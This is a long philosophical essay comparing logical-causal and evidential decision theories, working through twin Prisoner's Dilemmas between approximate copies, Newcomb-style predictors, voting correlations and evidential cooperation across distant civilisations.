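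It also follows that an arrow is relative to a particular reasoner at a particular stage of inquiry. This may be less damaging than it sounds, since Janzing and Schölkopf defend a similar relativity for ordinary causes. In their example, the genomes of two unrelated people are very similar, which calls for a common cause, namely that both people are human. But if we already have a general description of the human genome, the similarity needs no further explanation. So whether we should infer a causal link depends on our background information. However, their example only concerns whether there is a link, and the logi-causalist also needs to know its direction.

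### What two proofs have in common

Hebbar's last proposal works even if the agent already knows all the facts. It adapts a measure from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(*x*, *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints both *x* and *y*. Their algorithmic mutual information is:

```
I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)
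```

This holds up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. If *x* takes 1,000 bits, *y* takes 1,200, and the two together take 1,500, then they share 700 bits.

Hebbar applies the idea to proofs. Informally, two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure or, more loosely, if having a proof of one helps to prove the other. Since people become confident of many things without proving them, he would extend the measure to heuristic arguments.

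For this purpose we have to measure the proofs themselves, not the shortest programs that print them. A simple program can find the shortest proof of any theorem by checking all possible proofs in order of length. So even if a proof is enormous, the shortest program that prints it is hardly longer than the statement of the theorem, and two programs this short can have almost nothing in common. Limiting the program's running time would also avoid this problem.

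A similarity can be unimportant if a short rule accounts for it. In Janzing and Schölkopf's example, two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, which are the start of π. A match that long would normally suggest that they had conferred, but both could easily have thought of π separately. By the same standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators have almost nothing in common, because their shared display, "7,336", takes only a few bits to write down. If we compare proofs instead of displays, the calculators have everything in common, since the same addition proves what both will show. Proofs are the better choice for a logi-causalist.

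The measure is symmetric, so it can detect a link between two facts but not the link's direction. To find a direction, Janzing and Schölkopf use a conditional version with three or more strings. In their algorithmic Markov condition, the strings' joint complexity equals the sum of each string's complexity given its direct causes.

We can try this on the digits, using proof lengths. Suppose that both digits are even, and that X and Y each take 1,000 lines to prove, with no lines in common. A proof of Z, the statement "X and Y", then takes about 2,000 lines and contains the proofs of both. If X and Y are the causes, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 + 0, because Z follows from them immediately. If Z is the cause, the total is 2,000 + 0 + 0, because its proof already includes the other two. The totals are equal, so both graphs satisfy the condition.

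The numbers are the same if Z is "exactly one of X and Y", except that Z is then false and the 2,000 lines disprove it. This result differs from the one we got using probabilities, which gave a direction for "and". We could break the tie by adding that Z comes last because its proof uses the proofs of X and Y, but that would be using Kollin's order of proof again.

Janzing and Schölkopf have another way to find the direction of causation, which can work with only two variables. For example, suppose a switch has two positions and a measurement clusters around a different value for each. If the switch is the cause, it just moves the cluster. If the measurement were the cause, the mechanism that set the switch would have to fit the positions and widths of the clusters exactly, which would be a suspicious coincidence. The method requires a distribution of cases, so it might apply to a long series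 of predictions, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a single logical fact.

A commenter on Hebbar's post asked whether shared proofs could capture negative dependence, where the truth of one statement makes another less likely. Someone replied that a proof of A can't make B harder to prove, because we can always prove the two separately and combine the proofs. This explains why the measure is never negative, but it doesn't show that the measure can safely ignore negative dependence.

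The measure is never negative, but this probably doesn't matter for drawing the graph. Ordinary mutual information is never negative either, because it measures how much one question bears on another, not which answer it makes more likely. If one program always does the opposite of another, working out what the first does nearly settles what the second does, so the two proofs share almost everything and the programs are linked. Before it can choose, the agent still needs to learn from another source that the programs are opposites.

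### What would make a logical graph correct

Patterns of independence reveal ordinary causes because a causal graph, together with the functions relating its variables, generates the observations that we use to test it. Janzing and Schölkopf show that these patterns follow if each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. MacDermott and colleagues add that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. We can measure a logical fact by calculating it, but arithmetic has no noise, and nobody knows how to intervene on a sum. Without a rule that leads from the graph to the facts, the patterns in an agent's credences may only reflect how the agent thinks.

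In some cases, computation supplies a rule for the direction of logical causation. Each step of a running program is a function of earlier steps and the program's input. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that their algorithmic condition holds for models of roughly this kind, in which a short program computes each string from its causes and an independent input. If a predictor feeds the agent's output into a larger calculation, the arrows point from that output to the later steps that use it.

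But logi-causalists usually want arrows in more cases than this. A predictor might prove a theorem about the agent's code without running it, and the search for that proof may have no steps in common with the code. Arrows that follow the steps wouldn't connect the agent's output to this prediction, although it is just as reliable as one made by running the code.

It is also unclear whether a function is upstream of the machines that compute it. One could equally hold that a machine's behaviour comes first and determines which function describes it. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post from 2026, interprets the graphs of functional decision theory as a kind of Platonism. On this interpretation, the agent may be the abstract computation itself, which determines what happens in the physical world. The post expresses sympathy for such views but treats them as substantial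 claims that supporters should defend openly.

One commenter disagreed and thought that someone with ordinary metaphysical views could evaluate actions in an unusual way, for instance by whether they belong to the most successful strategy. This position is coherent and fits well with treating the graphs as modelling devices, but it leaves no direction of causation among the logical facts to discover.

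### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that mathematicians already suppose impossible things when they prove something by contradiction. They suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows until they reach an absurdity. An agent that supposed its output in this way would again face the problem that anything follows from an impossibility.

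A directed graph is meant to prevent this. Someone who intervenes on the equation in Hebbar's arithmetic example leaves everything upstream unchanged, so she doesn't conclude that 3³ isn't 27. This is a good answer if the graph has a definite direction, so Schwarz's objection makes the lack of a definition more serious.

His next worry is harder to answer. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while making the supposition, and elementary arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. If so, its revised credences aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense, because it is certain of some axioms but not of everything that follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from rules about preferences. Schwarz doubts this, because Joyce assumes that supposing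 something leaves the agent's probabilities coherent.

A logi-causalist can correctly reply that an agent with limited computing power never had fully coherent probabilities. Evidentialists need a weaker standard of coherence for the same reason, but conditional bets give them a natural one. It isn't clear what standard an agent's credences should meet after the agent has cut some of the arrows.

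Schwarz also asks how much else should change when an agent supposes that an algorithm's output is different, since a statement about that output isn't limited to one time and place. Suppose the theory in fact recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that it recommends A in the first problem, can the agent still assume that it recommends B′ in the second? If not, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. A graph with a separate node for each problem would keep B′ fixed, but a graph with a single node for the whole algorithm wouldn't settle whether B′ changes.

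One of Schwarz's cases shows how far the effects can spread. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make him miserable. He follows functional decision theory, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed it too. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would quite possibly never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children. His father's choice is downstream of the function they share, even though his father made it long ago. A commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of such fathers. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the connection to be certain, which seems enough to answer the objection.

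Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. It could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is true of some possible agents, whether or not they follow functional decision theory. A predictor who had studied such an agent would have predicted one-boxing. The choice and the prediction are still connected, but through the ordinary history of how the agent came to be as it is, so logical arrows are unnecessary.

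This resembles Taylor's policy-dependent source code and has the same difficulty: many kinds of agent take one box, and we have to decide which kind to imagine. It also does not cover cases like the human and alien calculators, where two programs match but share no history. If aliens have written a program identical to the agent's, their program would have been the same even if the agent had been a different kind. But if the agent conditions on being the kind that takes one box, it will expect the aliens' program to take one box too.

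## The Prisoner's Dilemma between exact and approximate copies

Evidentialists and logi-causalists agree about how an agent should treat an exact copy of itself, even one that aliens wrote, but they disagree about agents that are merely similar. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that almost any two real agents are merely similar, so logi-causalists who meet each other will usually defect.

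### An exact copy

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her "psychological twin", who reasons in the same way. The payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Defecting adds $1,000 to the agent's winnings whatever the twin does. If the twin cooperates, the agent receives $1,000,000 whether or not she defects. A causal decision theorist and her twin therefore both defect, and each leaves with $1,000.

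A logi-causalist sets the output of the function that she and her twin both compute. She gets $1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect". An evidentialist arrives at the same two figures by conditioning, because if she supposes that her algorithm outputs "cooperate", she is certain that her twin cooperates too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she can use either of their graphs for this game, the one with an arrow from her decision rule to her twin's or the one in which their shared source code is a common cause. Conditioning gives the same answer in both, so she doesn't have to decide which is right.

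Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating with a twin, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that functional decision theory does better in this case. MIRI's post on bad outcomes extends the argument for cooperation to any two agents who know that they are following functional decision theory, on the grounds that each runs the same decision-making procedure. Kollin doubts that two such agents would run the same procedure.

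### Two approximations of one theory

An ideal updateless agent would calculate the expected utility of every policy. Nobody has the computing power for that, so real agents who accept the theory have to approximate. One might estimate expected utilities from a random sample of outcomes, while another might use rough probabilities and rules of thumb.

Kollin pictures a decision theory as an enormous table that gives an action for every situation. Each node in the logical graph stands for one whole table. If two agents' tables differ in any entry, the tables correspond to different logical statements and need separate nodes.

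Both nodes are downstream of the ideal theory, on Kollin's account, because each agent tries to do what the ideal theory would recommend and sometimes gets it wrong. Kollin admits to having no great argument for this, but finds it natural to think of approximating as a function that takes the ideal theory as its input and adds some noise. The two agents' errors are independent of each other. The graph then looks like this:

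```
               ideal theory
              ↙            ↘
   my approximation    your approximation
          ↓                    ↓
      my choice           your choice
```

A logi-causalist intervenes on her own approximation, because that is the algorithm she runs. The do-operator cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to her approximation, and no arrow leads from her approximation to her opponent's. Her opponent is therefore just as likely to cooperate whichever option she considers, so defecting is worth $1,000 more. If her opponent reasons the same way, both defect.

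An evidentialist doesn't cut any links. If her approximation outputs "cooperate", the ideal theory probably recommends cooperating, so her opponent's approximation probably outputs "cooperate" too. She cooperates if this connection is strong enough.

The graph has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the ideal theory in place of air pressure. This makes Kollin's argument hard for a logi-causalist to dismiss. She can't simply reply that a common cause is good enough, because the smoking lesion is also a common cause, and she thinks evidentialists are wrong to let it affect their choice. She would have to explain how a shared ideal differs from a lesion.

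### The argument in numbers

Kollin doesn't say how similar the agents have to be, but an invented example gives some idea. Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and she and her opponent each independently follow its recommendation with probability 0.8.

If she cooperates, the ideal theory recommends cooperating with probability 0.8. Her opponent then cooperates either because it does and he follows it, or because it doesn't and he makes a mistake:

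```
P(he cooperates | I cooperate) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

P(he cooperates | I defect)    = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
```

For an evidentialist, cooperating is worth 0.68 × $1,000,000 = $680,000. Defecting is worth 0.32 × $1,001,000 + 0.68 × $1,000 = $321,000, so she cooperates. A logi-causalist uses a probability of 0.5 for both options. She values cooperating at $500,000 and defecting at $501,000, so she defects.

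The evidentialist's large advantage comes mostly from the payoffs. In Soares and Fallenstein's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With the same probabilities, cooperating is worth 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 and defecting is worth 0.32 × 3 + 0.68 × 1 = 1.64, so the evidentialist defects as well.

In both games, cooperating costs the agent a fixed amount, and her opponent's cooperation is worth another fixed amount to her. An evidentialist cooperates if her choice changes the probability of his cooperation by more than the ratio of the two. The ratio is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, in the million-dollar game and 1/2 in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If each agent follows the ideal theory with probability *a*, the change in probability is (2*a* − 1)²:

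| Accuracy of each agent | Change in probability | Evidentialist in the million-dollar game | Evidentialist with payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Defects | Defects |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The evidentialist starts to cooperate at an accuracy of about 0.516 in the million-dollar game and about 0.854 in the other game. The logi-causalist defects in both games at every accuracy below 1, as long as the two algorithms have separate nodes. At exactly 1, the tables are identical, so the algorithms share a single node and she cooperates. Kollin calls logical causation "brittle" because of this sudden change. The evidentialist also stops cooperating, but only when the agents are too different for the stakes.

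Soares and Fallenstein recognised early on that the opponent need not be a perfect copy. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent whose action is sure to match yours in nine cases out of ten. With the smaller payoffs, the expected payoff is then 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Two independent approximators would each need an accuracy of about 0.95 to agree that often. But a logi-causalist can't use the 90% figure until she knows where it comes from, because if it comes from a shared ideal, her intervention removes the correlation.

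The example also depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. If she knew, her own choice would give her no further evidence about her opponent's, because their errors are independent, and an evidentialist would defect. If she were 99% sure that it recommends cooperating, the probability of her opponent cooperating would be 0.798 given that she cooperates and 0.777 given that she defects. That difference of about 0.02 is enough for an evidentialist to cooperate in the million-dollar game but far too small in the other. So an evidentialist who has nearly worked out the ideal answer may lose her reason to cooperate even with a very similar opponent. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing screens off one agent's output from the other's, but this condition is hard to meet.

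Kollin adds that even highly correlated evidentialists may fail to cooperate if they are so bad at approximating their theory that they overlook the correlation. Working out correlations takes a lot of computation, and an agent with little computing power might do nearly as well most of the time by considering only causal effects. Such an agent would accept evidentialism but behave much like a causal decision theorist.

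### A small chance of running the same algorithm

A logi-causalist can reply that she doesn't know for certain that her opponent runs a different algorithm. Suppose she gives a probability *r* to his running exactly the same one, and believes that otherwise her choice makes no difference to his. The cases where the algorithms differ add the same amount to the value of both options, apart from the fixed cost of cooperating, so they cancel out:

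```
million-dollar game:    value(cooperate) − value(defect) = r × $1,000,000 − $1,000

payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0:     value(cooperate) − value(defect) = r × 2 − 1
```

She therefore cooperates if *r* is above 0.001 in the million-dollar game or above 1/2 in the other. The evidentialist uses the same thresholds, but for the change in conditional probability rather than *r*.

Kollin accepts that this reply works in principle, but objects that "the probability would not suffice", because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a decision theory and the slightest difference breaks the link.

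This is too strong as a general claim. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares chose, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared algorithm is enough, and an agent who put the chance at 1% would expect to gain $9,000 by cooperating. Her decision should also depend on what share of her likely opponents use the same approximation as she does, rather than on how many approximations are possible. There are infinitely many possible English sentences, but two strangers who meet before noon have a fair chance of both saying "good morning". If one in 500 of her likely opponents used her approximation, because they had all copied the same program, she should cooperate in the million-dollar game.

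Kollin's claim is much more plausible for agents who each worked out their own approximation, and for the smaller payoffs, where the agent would have to think the two algorithms are more likely than not to be the same. It is also more plausible if "the same" means that two tables agree about every situation, as Kollin assumes. By that standard, *r* might well be less than one in a thousand for almost any two people. So the disagreement is more about what makes two algorithms the same than about arithmetic.

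*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses a much looser standard. A pragmatic agent first works out what ordinary causal decision theory recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere that probably compute the same function as her decision process, once the inputs and outputs are relabelled. For each candidate, she calculates how well she could do if her choice also fixed what that process does, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. For the remaining probability, she assumes her choice has only its ordinary causal effects. If no match improves on the causal recommendation, she follows that recommendation.

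In the twin game this gives the rule for *r*, but *r* is now the probability that the relevant part of the agents' behaviour matches. Two programs that sort a list by different methods count as matching. So do two negotiators from the same culture who respond to low offers in the same way, even if they have nothing else in common. A calculator that reverses the sign of every answer matches an ordinary one, because anyone can translate between them.

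This is a sensible way to raise *r*, and it doesn't require two whole tables to agree. But it works better for agents who match perfectly in a limited area than for agents who match imperfectly everywhere. The pragmatic agent tests a suspected match by looking for inputs on which the two processes give different outputs. With two approximators who are each right 80% of the time, she would soon find some. She could look for a narrower area in which they always agree, but there may not be one.

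### Proving that a difference doesn't matter

Some differences between copies clearly shouldn't prevent cooperation. Kollin's comparison with physical copies raised the worry that painting one of the rooms another colour would break the link. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes how an agent could avoid this by reasoning about a record of her own computation. If she swaps the words "red" and "blue" throughout the record, every step is still valid. So the function must give the same output whether she is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one, or the reverse. Similarly, a proof that translating a program into another language never changes what it does would connect the two versions.

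This shows that a logi-causalist doesn't need literal identity. If she can prove that two outputs must be equal, it seems arbitrary to give them separate nodes and pretend that one could change without the other. But the method covers only differences that provably have no effect on the output, so it doesn't cover two approximators whose different errors sometimes lead to different outputs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) gets cooperation from proofs in another way. Its simplest program, FairBot, reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true"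 can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

The two programs can have different source code, but they must read each other's code and have enough time to find the proof, which few approximators can do. FairBot also follows a fixed rule instead of comparing its options by intervening on its output. One drawback of the rule is that FairBot cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. The result therefore shows that different programs can cooperate reliably, but not that they would do so by reasoning as logi-causalists.

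### "A close approximation of my algorithm"

Supporters of functional decision theory have often said that it can handle imperfect copies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says that the theory can take account of agents whose decision functions are merely similar, though it also says that an agent who follows the theory stops cooperating with one who doesn't share her function. In the twin game in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the agent reasons that if her algorithm output "defect", the other agent would defect too, because that agent is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm".

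Kollin objects that *Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't explain why a close approximation would be enough. The paper later says that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary". It adds that the theory needs a notion of similarity between distinct algorithms, and that nobody has a full account of one yet. So it states what a finished theory should imply and leaves the explanation for later. That is reasonable in a paper about other problems, but a logi-causalist can't cite the paper to show that her theory recommends cooperating with approximate copies.

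Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial explanation. They say that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence between them is weaker but doesn't disappear, as with their two calculators, either of which might malfunction. The example gives a good reason to infer one calculator's answer from the other's, but an evidentialist could say the same. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that logic forces the prediction and the action to agree insofar as the predictor made no errors. That sounds more like a logi-causalist's reason, but it assumes that the predictor is trying to compute the agent's own function.

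That assumption is often correct for predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor may well build a model of the particular agent. Kollin accepts that the prediction is then downstream of the agent's approximation, so even a logi-causalist should take one box. If the predictor is accurate 80% of the time, for example, setting the output to "one box" gives the opaque box an 80% chance of being full. Kollin is less sure about a predictor who is simply a good psychologist, and thinks that a logi-causalist might take both boxes in that case.

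In the twin game, both players approximate the same ideal, and neither models the other. The phrase "a close approximation of my algorithm" obscures this difference. Kollin describes a possible exception, in which the second player gets his approximation by adding some noise to the first player's recommendations. The first player's output then influences the second's. But the influence goes only one way, because two players can't each be downstream of the other in a graph of this kind. If the second player considered the logical effects of his own output, he would find that it had none on the first player, and he would defect.

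### Being ideal some of the time

Kollin answers several other attempts to rescue cooperation between logi-causalists. One, suggested by Caspar Oesterheld, is that the players might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy situations and approximate it only in hard ones. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is easy, so both might follow the ideal theory there. We could then split the table in two and give the part for easy situations its own node. Both players' choices would be downstream of that node, and each could ensure mutual cooperation by intervening on it.

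Kollin replies that both players would have to divide the table in exactly the same place. If one player's list of easy situations had a single extra entry, the two parts would be different logical statements again. The players would also need to be fairly confident that their divisions matched. This seems unlikely, since an agent with more computing power can follow the ideal theory in more situations. Besides, most important decisions are too messy for anyone to follow the ideal theory exactly.

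If the table were divided as finely as possible, with one node for each situation, it wouldn't matter what the players do elsewhere. Kollin doubts there is always a clear way to do this, particularly if situations vary continuously, and adds that agents who can only approximate the theory may not know all the possible situations in detail.

This is one of Kollin's weaker replies. The formula for functional decision theory already intervenes on a single output, the one for what the agent has observed, so a logi-causalist doesn't need a complete list of situations. Her problem is that the function's inputs also include the agent's probabilities and graph. Two people who use the same function but have slightly different probabilities are giving it different inputs, so they are asking about different outputs. Unless she can show that the difference doesn't matter, as with the coloured rooms,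 her account again requires an exact match.

### Common methods and common starting points

Different agents might converge on certain natural ways of approximating a decision theory, even without communicating. Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it helps evidentialists more than logi-causalists. If agents tend to use similar methods, their choices are more strongly correlated, so evidentialists can cooperate in more games. Logi-causalists benefit only if the methods are identical.

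Two agents are less likely to use identical methods if their computing resources are unequal. An agent with a powerful computer would have to give up some accuracy to approximate the theory in the same way as an agent with a weak one. She might agree to this if she chose her method as though she didn't know which of the two agents she would be. But she would have to take seriously the possibility of having been the weaker agent, and leave some of her computing power unused. Kollin isn't sure that an agent would want to do either.

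Another objection is that agents may start from a few basic principles and move towards an ideal theory only as they become more capable. Kollin imagines two developers who choose the initial principles for their AI systems and then let the systems grow and modify themselves. By the time the systems meet, small differences in their starting points or histories may have left them with little in common.

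Kollin accepts that evidentialists might then fail to cooperate. In the invented example, both agents' accuracy depended on a shared ideal, and without one the change in probability could be close to zero. But this doesn't help the logi-causalist, who now has even less reason to think that her output affects her opponent's. The systems might also become more alike as they grow, in which case an evidentialist could use the correlation before they were identical.

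### Acting as if one were the ideal agent

Lukas Finnveden considered an agent who doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends but knows that she and her opponent are both approximating it. He proposed that she could try to do what an ideal agent would do in her place, taking into account that her opponent's choice depends on the ideal agent's. She would then act as if she had partial influence over him.

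In the invented example, her opponent does what the ideal theory recommends 80% of the time. She expects him to cooperate with probability 0.8 if she imagines setting the ideal output to "cooperate" and acting on it, and 0.2 if she imagines setting it to "defect". In the million-dollar game, cooperating is then worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. With the smaller payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates in a game where the evidentialist defects. Her two probabilities differ by 0.6, compared with 0.36 for the evidentialist, because she ignores the chance that her own approximation is wrong.

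Kollin asks whether this influence is real. If it isn't, the agent is only pretending to have it, and it is unclear why she shouldn't defect. This seems to be the most serious problem with the proposal. An agent who runs one approximation and intervenes on something upstream of it is no longer evaluating the output of her own algorithm.

Kollin argues that even if we allow the pretence, it doesn't lead to mutual cooperation. Suppose an agent who imagines herself to be ideal plays against an ordinary approximator who doesn't. His choice has no effect on the ideal agent's, so he defects. The two players are also no longer in the same situation, since one is an ideal agent facing an approximator and the other is an approximator facing an ideal agent. Her choice therefore needn't affect his.

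If both players use the method, each imagines being an ideal agent who faces someone who merely thinks he is ideal. That opponent will believe both players are ideal, and will cooperate. An ideal agent could exploit this by defecting. Both players reason this way, so both defect.

This last step isn't fully convincing, because it relies on each player imagining that the other has a simpler game in mind. Suppose instead that both imagine the same game, in which an ideal agent plays against somebody who uses this method, and both know this. Their choices then approximate a single output, so each has the same reason to cooperate as before. Kollin says that a proper formalisation might show whether the influence is real. It would also have to specify which game each player has in mind. Without such a formalisation, the proposal is at best incomplete.

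### What counts as doing better

Evidentialists who are similar enough can earn much more than similar logi-causalists. Kollin warns against concluding from this that evidentialism is the better theory, because each theory is correct by its own standard and "there is no objective performance metric" to decide between them.

The payoffs alone don't settle which choice is better, because we still have to choose which outcomes to compare. In the million-dollar game, two players who both cooperate each get $999,000 more than two who both defect. But if we replace one cooperator with a defector and the other player still cooperates, the defector gets $1,000 more than the cooperator she replaced. An evidentialist will prefer the first comparison when the players are similar, because her own choice is evidence about which kind of pair she belongs to. A logi-causalist will prefer the second when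 the players run different algorithms, because she thinks her choice doesn't affect the other player's choice.

Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, even one who isn't identical. The conclusion is therefore only that people who want their updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents should, other things being equal, prefer the evidential version. A logi-causalist can accept this and still deny that it gives her a reason to cooperate with anyone whose choice she doesn't influence.

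## Coordination among many agents who differ

A weak correlation with one opponent rarely justifies much of a sacrifice. But an evidentialist can add up her weak correlations with thousands of people, and the total may be large. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asks how to estimate the number of extra votes a presidential candidate gets when one more person decides to vote for her, a number usually taken to be one.

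### Ten voters

A commenter on the exchange suggested starting with the simplest case, in which ten people vote for either candidate H or her opponent. Either each of them has a 40% chance of voting for H, or each has a 60% chance. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and a voter knows nothing else about the other nine.

If she votes for H, her credence in the 60% hypothesis should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If she votes against H, it should fall to 0.4. The number of votes she expects H to get from the other nine changes accordingly:

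```
If I vote for H:        9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68

If I vote against H:    9 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.32
```

An evidentialist therefore counts 0.36 votes on top of her own. If H needs six votes to win, she thinks H's chance of winning is about 55% if she votes for H and 25% if she doesn't.

A logi-causalist who shares no algorithm with the other voters treats her choice as affecting only her own vote. Whatever makes the electorate lean is upstream of her choice, like the air pressure in the barometer example, so her intervention cuts the connection between them. She expects H to get 4.5 votes from the others whatever she does, and puts H's chance of winning at 50% or 29%, depending on how she votes.

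The two views are close here, but the gap grows with the number of voters. With a million voters and the same two hypotheses, the evidentialist would count about 40,000 extra votes. The logi-causalist would still count one, unless she thought some other voters ran her algorithm.

Demski gives Beckstead the evidential answer, that it depends on how strongly one's decision correlates with other people's. But he doubts that this should change how anyone votes. If somebody votes only because of an argument about correlations, her decision is mostly evidence about the few other people who find such arguments persuasive, so she should act roughly as if she had one vote. He adds that this reasoning might underestimate the effect.

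### What a voter knows about herself

In the ten-voter example, the voter learns something from her own vote because she had no idea how she would vote, but most people do have some idea. Suppose she notices beforehand that she prefers H, and her preference is as good evidence of the electorate's mood as her vote would be. She should then immediately raise her credence in the 60% hypothesis to 0.6, and she expects 4.68 votes from the others whether or not she goes on to vote for H. Her preference screens off her vote from theirs, so even an evidentialist should count her choice as adding only one vote.

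This is again the tickle defence, which allows an evidentialist to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But she has to apply it consistently, and if self-knowledge removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, it may also remove correlations she wanted to use to justify cooperating.

Demski's claim that an evidential agent can learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem depends on the same mechanism. He thinks such an agent might take one box at first, because a preference for simple hypotheses leads it to expect its actions to correlate with similar things elsewhere. An invented case with the earlier prizes of $1 and $10 illustrates what happens next. The predictor correctly detects the agent's inclination 90% of the time. The agent also knows its own inclination, and occasionally acts against it by accident.

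While the agent is inclined to take one box, the opaque box is full 90% of the time, including when the agent takes both by accident. The agent therefore learns that taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $10. Once it becomes inclined to take both, the opaque box is full only 10% of the time, and the agent earns $2 on average. It can't get back to $9 by occasionally taking one box, because that now earns only $1 on average.

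If the predictor could also foresee the accidents, the correlation would remain and the agent would keep taking one box. Demski thinks a causal agent might also learn to take one box against a perfect predictor, since it could not discover by experiment that its choice makes no difference, though he says this requires some contentious assumptions.

An evidentialist can recover lost correlations by ignoring some of what she knows. Demski suggests asking how strong the correlation would be if we forgot "some" relevant information, and says it usually becomes much stronger. An updateless evidentialist ignores such information on principle, since she evaluates her policy from a point before she noticed her preference. But Demski calls his own version ad hoc, and he considers the choice of prior a basic problem for updateless theories. He isn't sure that realistic agents have a prior at all, since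 they may instead have a series of partly coherent states of belief.

Logi-causalists largely avoid this difficulty. An agent can intervene on her algorithm's output even if she already knows what it will be, and the output still affects her copies and any predictor who models her. She influences fewer agents than an evidentialist does, but knowing herself well doesn't weaken that influence.

### Distant civilisations

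Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the most ambitious use of correlations between agents. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) starts from Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that sufficiently similar players should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player's cooperation makes the other's more likely. He combines this with the view that the universe or multiverse is large enough to contain many other civilisations. Some of their inhabitants presumably reason about cooperation as we do but have different values. If we care about what happens where they live, we have a reason to take their values into account here, because doing so makes it more likely that they take ours into account there.

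The participants cannot communicate or check whether the others have done their part, so the correlation between their decisions is the only reason to cooperate. Without it, an agent that promoted distant agents' values would give something up and get nothing in return.

An invented example shows what sort of correlation ECL needs. A thousand civilisations value happiness and another thousand value knowledge. Each can give up one unit of what it values to produce three units of what the other group values. If they all do this, each group loses 1,000 units of what it values and gains 3,000.

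Suppose that when one civilisation helps, the probability that any other helps rises by 0.36, as it did for two approximators with an accuracy of 0.8. An evidentialist in a happiness-valuing civilisation has to count the expected losses as well as the gains. If her civilisation helps, it gives up one unit of happiness, and the other 999 of its kind can be expected to give up about 360 more in total. But the knowledge-valuing civilisations can be expected to produce 0.36 × 3 × 1,000 = 1,080 extra units, so helping is worth about 719 units overall.

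If the correlation with the other kind is only 0.05, helping brings in 150 units and loses about 361. In a large world, a weak correlation can be enough, provided that it isn't much weaker with agents who have different values than with agents who share one's own. With these payoffs, it has to be at least a third as strong.

DiGiovanni (2025) attacks the idea at this point in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced ones too. If he is right, an evidentialist can accept the whole argument for ECL and still have no reason to act differently.

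A logi-causalist has the same problem in a more severe form. In a large enough universe she probably has exact copies, but they share her values, so they have nothing to trade. If ten other happiness-valuing civilisations ran her exact algorithm, helping would be worthwhile only if at least four of the knowledge-valuing ones ran it too. They could all run the same algorithm if it takes an agent's values as an input. But she would then have to intervene on the algorithm's whole policy, because its output for an agent who values knowledge is a different logical fact from its output for her.

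She can also keep any cooperation that depends on distant agents predicting her by modelling her algorithm, since those predictions are downstream of it. She has to give up the rest of ECL, because it depends on a shared way of thinking that is upstream of everyone's choice.

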